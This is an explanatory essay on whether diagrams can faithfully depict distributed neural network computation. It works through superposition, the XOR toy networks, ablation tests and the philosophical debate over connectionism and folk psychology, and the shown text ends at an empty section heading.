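# Can diagrams faithfully represent distributed neural computation? Schematic explanation and the illusion of understanding

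## What is a distributed representation, and how are networks drawn?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, similar steps, each performed by a unit, or neuron. A unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a ReLU unit with no bias receives 2 and 3. With weights of 1 and −0.5, the total is 0.5, so the unit outputs 0.5. With weights of 1 and −1, the total is −1, so the unit outputs 0. The output is called the unit's activation for that input.

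Units come in layers, and each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before it. Engineers choose the number of layers and the number of units in each, but training sets the weights by adjusting them slightly over many examples until the outputs are right. So engineers know exactly how a network is wired but still have to find out what it has learned.

A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector, which can also be seen as a point. With one axis per unit, two units give a point on a sheet of paper and three give a point in a room. A layer in a large language model has thousands of units, so each input corresponds to one point in a space of thousands of dimensions, called the layer's activation space. Nobody can picture such a space, but distances and angles work in it much as they do on paper.

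Transformers, the design behind today's language models, split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that vector as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. Every layer adds to the same few thousand numbers, and the total doesn't show which layer contributed what.

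### One unit per concept, or one pattern per concept

The simplest way to store concepts in a network is to give each its own unit. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this a local representation and noted that it is very convenient because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge in it. A wiring diagram of such a network, with names written on the units, is therefore also a diagram of the knowledge in the network. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many items.

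A network with four units, each either on (1) or off (0), could record which coloured shape is in front of a camera. A local code uses one unit per object, so it might use 1000 for a red circle and 0100 for a blue square, and it can represent only four objects. A distributed code uses patterns across all the units, such as 1100 for a red circle, 1010 for a blue square and 0110 for a green triangle. Four on/off units have 2⁴ = 16 patterns, enough for every combination of four colours and four shapes. *Distributed Representations*, an informal note by Olah (2023), borrows the coloured shapes from the neuroscientist Thorpe; the patterns here are arbitrary.

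This saving makes individual units harder to interpret. The first unit is on for both the red circle and the blue square, which share neither colour nor shape. It is on in eight of the sixteen patterns, so its activation alone does not identify an object. The distributed code also has trouble representing two objects at once. In the local code, a red circle beside a blue square is 1100, with one unit on for each object. In the distributed code, combining their patterns, 1100 and 1010, switches on three units and gives 1110, which is the pattern for a different object.

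A middle option uses one unit for each colour and one for each shape, so eight units cover the sixteen objects and a red circle activates two units. Many people also call this code distributed, since no unit stands for "red circle". Olah argues that the word has been used for two different strategies. In composition, an object is represented as a combination of independent parts, while in superposition, unrelated things share units. The difference matters for drawing the network, because a diagram of the compositional code can accurately label each of its eight boxes with a colour or shape, while no box can be labelled in a diagram of the dense four-unit code.

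Hinton and colleagues pointed to generalisation as a reason for a network to use distributed representations. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the weights attached to the chimpanzee pattern. Gorillas have a similar pattern over the same units, so the network's predictions about gorillas change too, with no extra mechanism. In a local code, the gorilla unit would be unaffected. They also warned against taking the idea too far, since a system can keep separate modules for very different jobs, such as mental images and sentence structures, and use distributed patterns inside each one. They called this arrangement "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A box drawn round a whole module may therefore be accurate even where a box for a single concept is not.

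### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a dog's ear, or the fact that a word is plural. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in activation space, with its strength given by a weighted sum of the units' activations. In a layer of two units, the direction (0.6, 0.8) defines a feature whose strength is 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second. At the point (3, 4) its strength is 5. At (4, −3) it is zero, although both activations are far from zero. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

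The best-known evidence that concepts are represented as directions comes from the vectors language systems assign to words. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman", which gives the vector for "queen". Barez and colleagues now define a feature more loosely, as any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and affects behaviour related to it, because some concepts seem to lie along curved surfaces rather than straight lines.

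Single neurons can be hard to interpret. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, spent thousands of hours studying the units of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Many had a plain meaning, but one responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. To check whether these had something subtle in common, the researchers generated images that strongly excite the neuron. The images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bonnets separately. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make connections harder to trace, because if one with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

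*Local vs distributed representations* (2024) reports three online experiments with 560 people. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly excite a neuron, or a direction computed from many neurons, and nine that barely do. They then chose which of two new pictures belonged with the strong set. People found this easier for directions than for single neurons, and the difference was largest in the deepest layers. The task measures whether a set of pictures looks coherent, which takes less than understanding what the network does with it.

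### Superposition, with numbers

In one layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars. The next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of giving it a neuron of its own. They called this superposition, and the term now means storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This is possible because a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular.

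The smallest interesting case fits on paper. Take three features and two units, and point the features 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

- feature 1 at (1, 0)
- feature 2 at (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3 at (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores an input by adding up the directions of the active features. It reads a feature back by multiplying the stored point by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products. When only feature 1 is active, the stored point is (1, 0). Reading feature 1 gives the correct value, 1. Reading feature 2 or feature 3 should give 0 but gives −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. This error is called interference. Here it is negative, so a ReLU after the reading step sets it to zero and the input is recovered exactly.

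| Active features (each at strength 1) | Stored point | Readings for 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel, and the result is the same as if none were. The scheme is therefore useful only when features are sparse (rarely active). If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.7% of inputs.

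Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to learn the directions rather than setting them by hand. Each network had to compress a list of features x into a narrower layer and reconstruct it as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions and b is a bias. When features were active most of the time, the networks kept only the most important ones, as many as the layer had dimensions. As features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, in regular arrangements including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Without the ReLU, storing extra features never had a net benefit. These were toy networks with artificial data. In large language models superposition remains a hypothesis, and there is some dispute over whether it is what makes neurons polysemantic.

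### Four kinds of drawing

People draw networks for four different purposes, and similar-looking pictures can commit the person who drew them to very different claims. InceptionV1 can serve as the example for all four purposes.

An architecture drawing shows which layers a network has and which feeds which. For InceptionV1 it would be a chain of blocks, some of them split into parallel branches. The same drawing describes the network before training, when the weights are still random, so it doesn't show what the network has learned. These drawings also tend to leave out details of the architecture itself. In *Neural Circuit Diagrams*, Abbott (2024) examined the figures in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, probably the most widely copied drawings in the field. They depict attention, the step in which each position in a text gathers information from others, using three sets of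 vectors called queries, keys and values. Abbott found that the figures leave unclear where the three sets come from and along which axes of the data the operations run. They also don't show that the keys and values may come from a text of a different length than the queries, which is part of why the design works so well for language. Some omissions are deliberate. In *An evidence-based guidance framework for neural network system diagrams*, Marshall, Freitas and Jay (2025) interviewed twelve researchers, one of whom draws to give "the intuition rather than the specification".

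A flat map of activation space is a scatter of points on a page. Each point usually represents a layer's activations on one input, reduced from many dimensions to two. Barez and colleagues trace the practice back at least to Elman, who in 1991 used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which points vary most, to follow a small network's internal state as it read a sentence word by word. An activation atlas of InceptionV1 lays out pictures of what the network can represent. The maker of such a map claims that things close together on the page are close together in activation space. The map shows no steps, so it doesn't explain how the network gets from one layer to the next.

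A circuit diagram makes a claim about steps. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out a particular behaviour. In the diagram, the nodes are neurons, features or larger components, and the arrows are the connections between them. In a simple circuit in InceptionV1, window detectors excite a car detector from the top of its field of view, and wheel detectors excite it from the bottom. A test can refute this causal claim, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when the weights change. Some circuits are meant to cover a behaviour over many inputs, while an attribution graph describes why a model behaves as it does on one specific example (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*).

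The last of the four kinds of drawing, the labelled schema, is the easiest to read. It explains the computation in words, such as "wheels below, windows above, therefore a car." InceptionV1's curve detectors show how much a schema compresses. The connection from one early curve detector to a later one is a five-by-five grid of 25 weights. Olah and colleagues summarize these as one idea, that the later neuron responds to a matching small curve at each point along a larger one. They mention "a long tail of smaller connections" to other features but set it aside. Someone who draws a schema makes the same causal claim as someone who draws a circuit diagram, but also claims that the words correctly name what the parts respond to and that whatever is missing does not matter much, so a schema can be wrong in more ways than the other three kinds of drawing.

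In practice, a single diagram can mix these kinds. A circuit diagram with nodes labelled "wheels" and "windows" is already partly a schema, and an arrow looks the same whether it stands for a cable in a blueprint, a measured influence or a logical inference. Readers under time pressure may not check which is meant. Three of the twelve researchers Marshall and colleagues interviewed look at a paper's diagram before they read its text.

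In 1986, Hinton and colleagues described a related hazard in networks whose designers set every connection by hand. Such a designer easily comes to feel that the network makes sense. But if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences, they wrote, "this understanding can often be illusory". Someone looking at a drawing of a trained network knows even less about it than that designer knew about the hand-built one. This raises the questions of whether a few boxes and arrows can faithfully represent a computation spread over thousands of units, how anyone would check, and whether such drawings inflate people's sense of how much they understand.

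## What would make a diagram of a network faithful?

We can judge a diagram of a network by whether the conclusions readers draw from it, following its conventions, are true of the network. This is a more useful test than visual resemblance, since weights and activations have no appearance to copy. Psychologists, logicians and philosophers of biology have studied what people conclude from diagrams, though mostly from diagrams of things simpler than neural networks.

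### What readers get from a diagram

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguished two ways in which a diagram and a text can be equivalent. A diagram and a text are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer the same information from both. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other.

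In one of their examples, the solver has to find the ratio of two weights that balance on a system of pulleys. A rope over pulley A carries the first weight at its left end and helps to hold up the second at its right end. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley C also helps to hold up the second weight. With a sketch, the solver can move from each part to its neighbour. If the first weight is 1, the first rope pulls with a force of 1 on each side of pulley A, so pulley A pulls on the other rope with a force of 2. That rope lifts pulley C from both sides, which gives 4, and the first rope adds 1, so the second weight is 5. A solver who has only the sentences must search them at every step for the next mention of the same rope.

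Larkin and Simon attributed the advantage of diagrams mainly to easier search, because a diagram can place facts that are used together near each other, and to easier recognition, because readers see features such as crossings and slopes at once. They found the same benefits in "artificial" diagrams such as supply and demand curves, where positions on the page don't stand for positions in the world, as is also true of circuit diagrams of networks. The benefits also depend on the reader, since a chess expert sees an open file (a column of empty squares) where a beginner sees only separate squares.

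Readers can draw some conclusions from a finished diagram with almost no reasoning. Shimojima (2002), in *The Inferential-Expressive Trade-Off*, calls these free rides and gives the example of a table of printers. A circle in the table means that a model has a function, and a blank means that it doesn't. Someone fills in the rows for printers A, B and C from three separate statements about what each can do. The column for function F2 is blank in all three rows, so the reader can see that none of the printers has F2, although none of the three statements includes that conclusion.

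The same table has a drawback, which Shimojima calls over-specificity. Someone who wants to record only that exactly two models have function F1 must also choose which two, and put a circle or a blank in every other cell. Stenning and Oberlander (1992), in *Implementing Logics in Diagrams*, trace the observation back to Bishop Berkeley, who noted that a drawn triangle has to be of one kind, although the word "triangle" covers every kind. They argue that this limit on abstraction also makes diagrams easy to process, as long as the task doesn't need the missing abstractions.

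Conventions can restore some of the lost abstraction. "Some A are B" fits four arrangements of two circles: they may partly overlap, A may lie inside B, B inside A, or they may coincide. Stenning and Oberlander cover all four with one diagram of overlapping circles, shading the region that must have members and leaving the others open. A network diagram needs similar conventions. Drawing a single box for "car" gives the feature one location, even if the network spreads it over several neurons, as InceptionV1 does. And unless the diagram has a symbol for "unknown", someone who doesn't know whether one component affects another still has to draw an arrow or leave it out.

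### Lessons from biology

*Explanation in two dimensions* (Perini, 2005) compares two diagrams of F1 ATPase, an enzyme complex that makes ATP, the molecule that powers much of the cell. The first shows the complex as three arcs, each in a loose, tight or open state, with arrows for the changes between states. It leaves out the real shapes of the parts, and a paragraph of text could give the same information. But it shows the parts and their relations together, which suits an explanation of what a whole can do in terms of what its parts do. The second diagram plots the enzyme's chain of amino acids in space. This drawing is indispensable because nobody could work out the shape from a list of coordinates.

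Perini also argues that a diagram has no advantage over words if the explanatory relations can't be shown by position or some other visible property. Superposition, in which a network stores features in overlapping directions, is a difficult case. With 10,000 features, there are about 50 million pairs whose overlap might matter, and a row of separate boxes shows none of these overlaps.

In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. They add that a diagram of a mechanism is static, so the reader has to imagine the mechanism running. In the psychologist Mary Hegarty's experiments, people worked through pulley systems one pulley at a time, although real pulleys move together, and found it harder to reason backwards than forwards. Bechtel and Abrahamsen note that when many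 parts change one another at once, people lose track, and scientists turn to scale models or computer simulations. Readers can therefore make wrong predictions even from an accurate diagram of a network.

### Exact diagrams exist

Given enough space, a diagram could show a network completely. It would have a node for every unit and an arrow for every weight, labelled with the weight's value, along with the biases and activation functions. This is the network's computational graph, and an engineer could rebuild the network from it.

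Mathematicians have also developed stricter notations, such as string diagrams, in which boxes stand for processes and wires for whatever passes between them. Category theory, the mathematics of composing processes, gives every arrangement a precise meaning. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) shows how to draw decision trees, transformers and many other models this way. A whole neural network becomes a "typically huge" string diagram, essentially equivalent to its computational graph. This precision permits a kind of proof. If no route leads from an input to an output, the input can't influence that output.

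An exact diagram still needn't mean anything to its reader. Tull and colleagues treat interpretation as a separate step, in which someone matches the parts of the diagram to human concepts. A wire might correspond to brightness, for example, with 0 for dark and 1 for bright. In most neural networks only the inputs and outputs come with such meanings, whereas in small rule-based models the internal parts have them too. Tull and colleagues discuss one such model, which predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its string diagram is exact and fits on a page, and every box has a plain meaning.

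Other notations save space by using one symbol for many numbers. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) traces one of them, graphical tensor notation, to diagrams that Penrose and colleagues introduced in physics in 1971. The notation draws a tensor, an array of numbers with any number of axes, as a shape with one line for each axis. Joining two lines means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, uses it to draw an induction head, a transformer circuit that continues a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the last time. Abbott points out that such notations express linear operations elegantly but are poorly suited to non-linear ones, such as ReLU, and to copying data.

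Abbott's own neural circuit diagrams handle both. They show the axes of the data as wires, so a reader can see which axis each operation runs along. Each section of a diagram can also correspond to a module of code. One of Abbott's examples is a small network that recognises handwritten digits by passing a 784-pixel picture through layers of 512, 512 and 10 units. A boldface L stands for each layer's learned weights, and the three Ls together stand for 669,706 numbers, counting the biases. The diagram specifies the operations exactly but, like any architecture drawing, doesn't show what the network has learned.

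### The price of drawing every weight

In a language model with a few billion weights, a typical weight matrix for one step in one layer is 4,096 by 16,384. A full drawing of it needs an arrow for each number, or about 67 million arrows. At one arrow per square millimetre, the drawing would cover 67 square metres, about the floor area of a small flat, and it would really need more room because arrows have length and cross one another. A reader who spent one second on each arrow, day and night, would need more than two years to get through this matrix, and the model has dozens like it.

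In Larkin and Simon's terms, the drawing is informationally equivalent to the matrix, but it no longer makes the information easier to find, which is what made diagrams worth drawing. A figure with 67 arrows would be readable, but it would keep only one weight in a million. The practical question is how faithful a diagram can be while staying small enough to read.

Leaving out arrows also changes what a gap in the diagram means. In the complete graph, a missing arrow means a weight of zero, and a missing route guarantees that there is no influence. Once someone has deleted the small weights, a gap can mean either no influence or influence through weights below the cut-off, so a reader can no longer infer from it that there is no influence. Even in the complete graph, a route does not guarantee influence, because two routes from the same input can have opposite effects and cancel out.

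### Same outputs, different steps

Suppose a network has to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Two small networks both do this:

- Network A: relu(x − y) + relu(y − x)
- Network B: relu(x + y) − 2 relu(x + y − 1)

Both networks have two inputs, two hidden units (units between the inputs and the output) and one output, so a drawing of the architecture is the same for each. The table shows the hidden units' activations and the networks' outputs.

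| Input (x, y) | A: hidden units | A: output | B: hidden units | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |

Network A compares its inputs. When the inputs are zeros and ones, one hidden unit detects "x but not y", the other detects "y but not x", and the output adds the two. Network B's first hidden unit counts the inputs that are on, its second detects when both are on, and the output subtracts twice the second from the first. A labelled diagram of either network is easy to draw and understand, but it would not accurately describe the other network.

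A simplified account of a network is behaviourally faithful to the degree that it reproduces the network's outputs, and mechanistically faithful to the degree that it reaches them by the same internal steps. The counting schema has perfect behavioural faithfulness to network A on all four ordinary inputs, but it describes the wrong steps. The input (0.5, 0.5) exposes the error, because A outputs 0 and B outputs 1.

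Testing more inputs won't always expose a wrong account of how a network computes its output. The formula 2 relu(x − y) + y − x describes a third network, with one hidden unit and direct links from the inputs to the output. It gives the same output as network A for every pair of numbers but computes it by different steps, so comparing outputs alone can't tell the two networks apart.

Ablation, which removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a substitute value, can reveal the difference. Setting the second hidden unit to zero in network A makes it wrongly give 0 on (0, 1). The same ablation in network B leaves that answer correct but makes the network give 2 on (1, 1). In the third network, setting the only hidden unit to zero produces −1 on (1, 0). All of these tests use ordinary inputs. A faithfulness score computed only from an intact network's outputs can't provide this information.

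Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that researchers often look inside networks because many algorithms can perform the same task. But they warn against dismissing behavioural evidence, because carefully chosen edge cases can reveal behaviour characteristic of a particular algorithm, as (0.5, 0.5) does here. They also reject the idea that every network has one true decomposition into parts. They argue that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that different purposes call for different levels of detail.

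The small networks show the limits of this pluralism. A single box labelled "is exactly one input on?" is a coarse but accurate description of all three networks, as long as the inputs are zeros and ones. A diagram with boxes for "how many are on" and "both on" describes the hidden units, and that description is false of network A whatever the reader's purpose.

### When a false drawing is good enough

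Any readable diagram of a large network will omit things and will probably distort some of what it keeps. Two philosophers have defended such inaccuracy in science generally. Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), calls useful departures from the truth "felicitous falsehoods". For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. No real molecules are like this, but the law helps people understand gases because it brings out a feature that real gases share. Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), argues that science is full of idealisations because it aims at human understanding, and people, whose minds are limited, understand a complicated world by picking out causal patterns in it. A model can get such a pattern right while being false about much else.

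Both arguments support some simplified network diagrams. The one-line summary of InceptionV1's curve detectors, for example, replaces a grid of weights with a pattern those weights really have. But neither argument justifies using the counting schema to explain network A, because the causal pattern it shows is wrong. Someone could use the schema to predict A's answers on zeros and ones, but couldn't safely use it to decide which unit to change.

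It is also hard to tell which falsehoods in a network diagram are harmless. Suppose a diagram keeps one connection that contributes 1 to a unit's total and drops 10,000 connections that contribute 0.001 each. If their signs are random, the dropped contributions mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. If they all have the same sign as the connection in the diagram, they add up to 10, which is ten times its contribution. Physicists know that the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressures and low temperatures. Researchers have no equally general rule for when a network's small weights can be ignored, so they have to measure the effect of leaving them out.

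The philosopher Carl Craver, in *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006), distinguishes how-possibly accounts, which describe parts and activities that could produce a phenomenon, from how-actually accounts, which describe the ones that do. A mechanism sketch is an incomplete account, with gaps that its author may hide behind vague words such as "process" or "encode". In this scheme, an account can be incomplete or inaccurate without being both. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, reports that Craver and other philosophers of mechanism expect explanations to come from a "largely veridical" representation of the system responsible, which leaves open how much inaccuracy is acceptable.

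The counting schema is only a how-possibly account of network A. It shows that two hidden units are enough to compute exclusive-or, but it gives no reason to think that A works that way. A diagram with one box labelled "compare x and y" is a sketch of A, which is true but doesn't show how the comparison happens. Many boxes in diagrams of large models are at best like this one, and a label such as "handles grammar" marks a place where an explanation is still missing. Such a sketch can guide further research as long as its author marks the gaps.

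A how-actually account needs evidence that its boxes correspond to working parts. Bechtel and Abrahamsen cite Craver's remark that anyone could dice a system into cubes, but the cubes wouldn't perform the operations that explain what the system does. Identifying real working parts can take decades. In 1949 the cell biologists George Palade and Albert Claude argued that the Golgi apparatus, a structure visible in stained cells, was an artefact of the preparation, and they produced similar-looking structures from materials like those used in staining. Palade later showed that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area, where the cell packs them for secretion. Serious doubts about the structure ended once its function was known.

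Unlike Palade, people who study artificial networks can read every weight and activation exactly and change any of them at will, so they have less excuse for stopping at a how-possibly account. Someone who presents a diagram as how-actually should be able to name the units or directions behind each box, predict what ablating them will do to the output, and say for which inputs the prediction should hold. The comparing schema of network A meets this standard when the inputs are zeros and ones. Its first box is the unit relu(x − y). Removing that unit should make the answer wrong only for (1, 0), and it does.

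## Why have philosophers doubted that boxes and arrows fit distributed representations?

In the exclusive-or networks, each box of a correct diagram corresponds to a unit that an experimenter can remove. In the late 1980s, several philosophers and cognitive scientists argued that many networks have no removable part for each concept or belief. They were writing about the human mind, at a time when connectionists, who model thinking with neural networks, were challenging an older approach that treats thinking as the step-by-step manipulation of symbols. Boxes and arrows suit the older approach well, since each symbol can have its own box.

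### Concepts as approximations

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, observed that a beginner in physics consciously follows rules that a teacher can put into words, while an expert often just sees the answer. Symbolic models assume that the expert follows similar rules unconsciously. Smolensky proposed instead that intuition runs on a network whose units stand for features finer than any concept people consciously use. One of his examples is a 1986 model that turns English verbs into the past tense, such as "go" into "went". Its units stand for features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", and it represents "go" as a large pattern over these units.

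Simple formulas describe exactly how the units affect one another. The formulas don't include the patterns of activity, so someone has to work out how one pattern affects another, usually only approximately. Smolensky concluded that a description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise.

A single ReLU unit shows why it is hard to draw an exact arrow between concepts. Suppose the pattern for "dog" adds 1 to the unit's total and the pattern for "toy" subtracts 2. When only "dog" is present, the unit outputs 1. When both are present, the total is −1 and the unit outputs 0, as it would with "toy" alone. An arrow from "dog" labelled "1" is therefore right in the first context and wrong in the second, although no weight has changed. On Smolensky's view, such an arrow can still be a useful approximation, like other idealisations. He proposed a hypothesis about intuition and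 did not try to prove it.

### What counts as distributed?

Researchers have used the word "distributed" loosely. The philosopher Tim van Gelder separated several senses of it in 1991, and a textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, follows him. In the weakest sense, a representation is distributed if it extends over many units. A diagram can show this by drawing one box around all of them. In a coarse code, each unit responds to a wide range of inputs, and the overlap between several ranges locates an item precisely. A diagram can show these ranges as overlapping circles.

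Van Gelder thought "distributed" should have a stronger meaning, that the same units or weights represent several things at once. He called this superposition, using the term more broadly than current research on networks, which requires more features than dimensions. In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), he had already argued that a single state of such a system represents many contents together. He considered this incompatible with both symbols and mental images, as cognitive scientists usually define them. It is also a problem for diagrams, because a box drawn around the units for one item also encloses the units for the others.

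However, a few items or many may share the same units or weights. A Hopfield network, which stores patterns in a common set of weights, can reliably hold far fewer patterns than it has units. The LibreTexts chapter also points out that some symbolic models share parts. They define a concept by a list of features, so "has fur" helps to define both "dog" and "cat". This sharing is compositional, like the code with one unit for each colour and shape, and is just as easy to draw.

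### A network with no place for a belief

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, beliefs do not exist. They took no position on whether memory works that way.

According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense treats beliefs as separate items that have meanings and cause things, which they called propositional modularity. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he infers that the butler is lying. Common sense assumes that there is a fact about whether Clouseau relied on his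 belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

An older kind of memory model, the semantic network, fits these assumptions so well that the model and its diagram are almost the same thing. It has an oval for each stored proposition, with labelled lines to the concepts involved. A modeller can erase one oval without changing the rest. A search through the network may also finish without activating a particular proposition, such as the one that cats have paws.

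Ramsey and colleagues trained a neural network called Network A to classify sixteen sentences as true or false. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which gave it 68 weights plus the biases. They encoded each sentence as a string of ones and zeros, with 11000011 for "dogs" and 00001111 for "have fur". They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for all ten true sentences and below 0.1 for all six false ones. The network also classified "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales" correctly, neither of which was in the training set.

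Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Many weights and hidden units take part in every answer, and each of them helps with many sentences.
2. No separate part of the network therefore stores "Dogs have fur".
3. So it makes no sense to ask whether that stored proposition helped to cause a particular answer.
4. Common sense requires such questions to have answers, so if human memory works this way, nothing in it matches what common sense calls a belief.

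Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, this would add one oval. But Network B differed from Network A in many places, and the differences didn't correspond to the new sentence. Networks trained on other slightly different lists would differ in other ways. Ramsey and colleagues wrote that, in terms of units and weights, the networks that store "Dogs have fur" form only a "chaotically disjunctive set".

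This comparison is weaker than it looks because training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sixteen sentences would normally differ throughout as well. A better test would look for a change to Network A's weights that adds or removes one sentence without changing the other answers. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden code allowing such changes might exist. A word processor, for instance, may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory and still delete that sentence alone. They agreed that finding such a code in their networks would seriously damage their argument, but thought their critics had to show that one was likely.

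They also considered whether a belief might be the pattern of activity over the four hidden units when the network processes a sentence. They objected that beliefs last longer than these patterns do. Someone who knows that kangaroos are marsupials still believes it while thinking about lunch. This is a fair objection to treating patterns as beliefs, but it matters less for diagrams. An attribution graph describes what happens on one input, so its nodes can stand for temporary states.

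### Causes without separate parts

The philosopher Andy Clark replied that a belief can be a cause even if no part of the network is dedicated to it alone. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, describes Clark's test, which is to ask what would have happened without the belief. Someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. The person wouldn't have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but still would have without the belief that cats have fur.

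Stich objected that the test fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. If he hadn't had it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so the test wrongly implies that the train belief played no part. Ablation experiments have the same weakness, since another component may take over from the one removed. Removing the two components separately and together can reveal some of these cases.

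Clark later moved further from tying beliefs to internal parts. In *Dealing in Futures* he argues that talk of beliefs describes the skills and knowledge of a whole organism, whose internal parts may divide up the work in ways nobody would guess. That may be enough to justify talk of beliefs, but it doesn't help someone diagram a mechanism, because the boxes are meant to stand for internal causes.

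Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, attacked the inference that a representation has no causal role if it is not a separate part. The inference works only if a representation must be a separate part to have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues had given no argument for that. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offered a counterexample to the idea that activating some units and connections must activate every representation stored in them. According to Egan, one can also add or delete a single representation in their network, even though that representation is spread out.

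An even simpler memory, with two weights, shows how this is possible. It multiplies each of two inputs by its weight and adds the products. It must output 4 for the input (1, 1) and 2 for the input (1, −1). The weights (2, 2) give 4 and 0, so they store only the first of these facts, while the weights (1, −1) give 0 and 2, so they store only the second. Adding the two sets of weights gives (3, 1), which stores both facts.

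| Weights | Answer to (1, 1) | Answer to (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1): both facts stored | 4 | 2 |
| (2, 2): second fact subtracted | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 1): first weight removed | 1 | −1 |
| (3, 0): second weight removed | 3 | 3 |

Neither weight belongs to just one fact, and removing either weight makes both answers wrong. Yet subtracting (1, −1) from the weights deletes the second fact and leaves the first intact. When the input is (1, 1), the second fact contributes 1 − 1 = 0 to the answer, even though both of the weights that carry it are in use. A box for the second fact can therefore be accurate if it stands for a combination of weights.

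The separation is exact because the two inputs are perpendicular. Two weights can't keep three facts apart in this way, so deleting one fact would disturb at least one of the others. Network A had to handle sixteen overlapping inputs with four hidden units, so it may allow only a rough separation. Forster and Saidel's reply therefore refutes the claim that shared storage rules out separate causes, but it doesn't show that every network has them.

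Experiments that damage a network can make its parts look more specialized than they are. The LibreTexts chapter describes work from 1994 by the psychologist Martha Farah, who built distributed networks that lost specific abilities when she damaged them, much as some patients with brain injuries do. A specific loss therefore doesn't prove that the damaged part was devoted to the lost ability. In 2005 Medler, Dawson and Kingstone trained a network with sixteen hidden units on a logic problem and removed the units one at a time. The more local a unit's function was, the more severe and specific the loss. This suggests that training can produce fairly local parts even in a connectionist network, so researchers have to check how distributed each network is.

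### The demand for structured symbols

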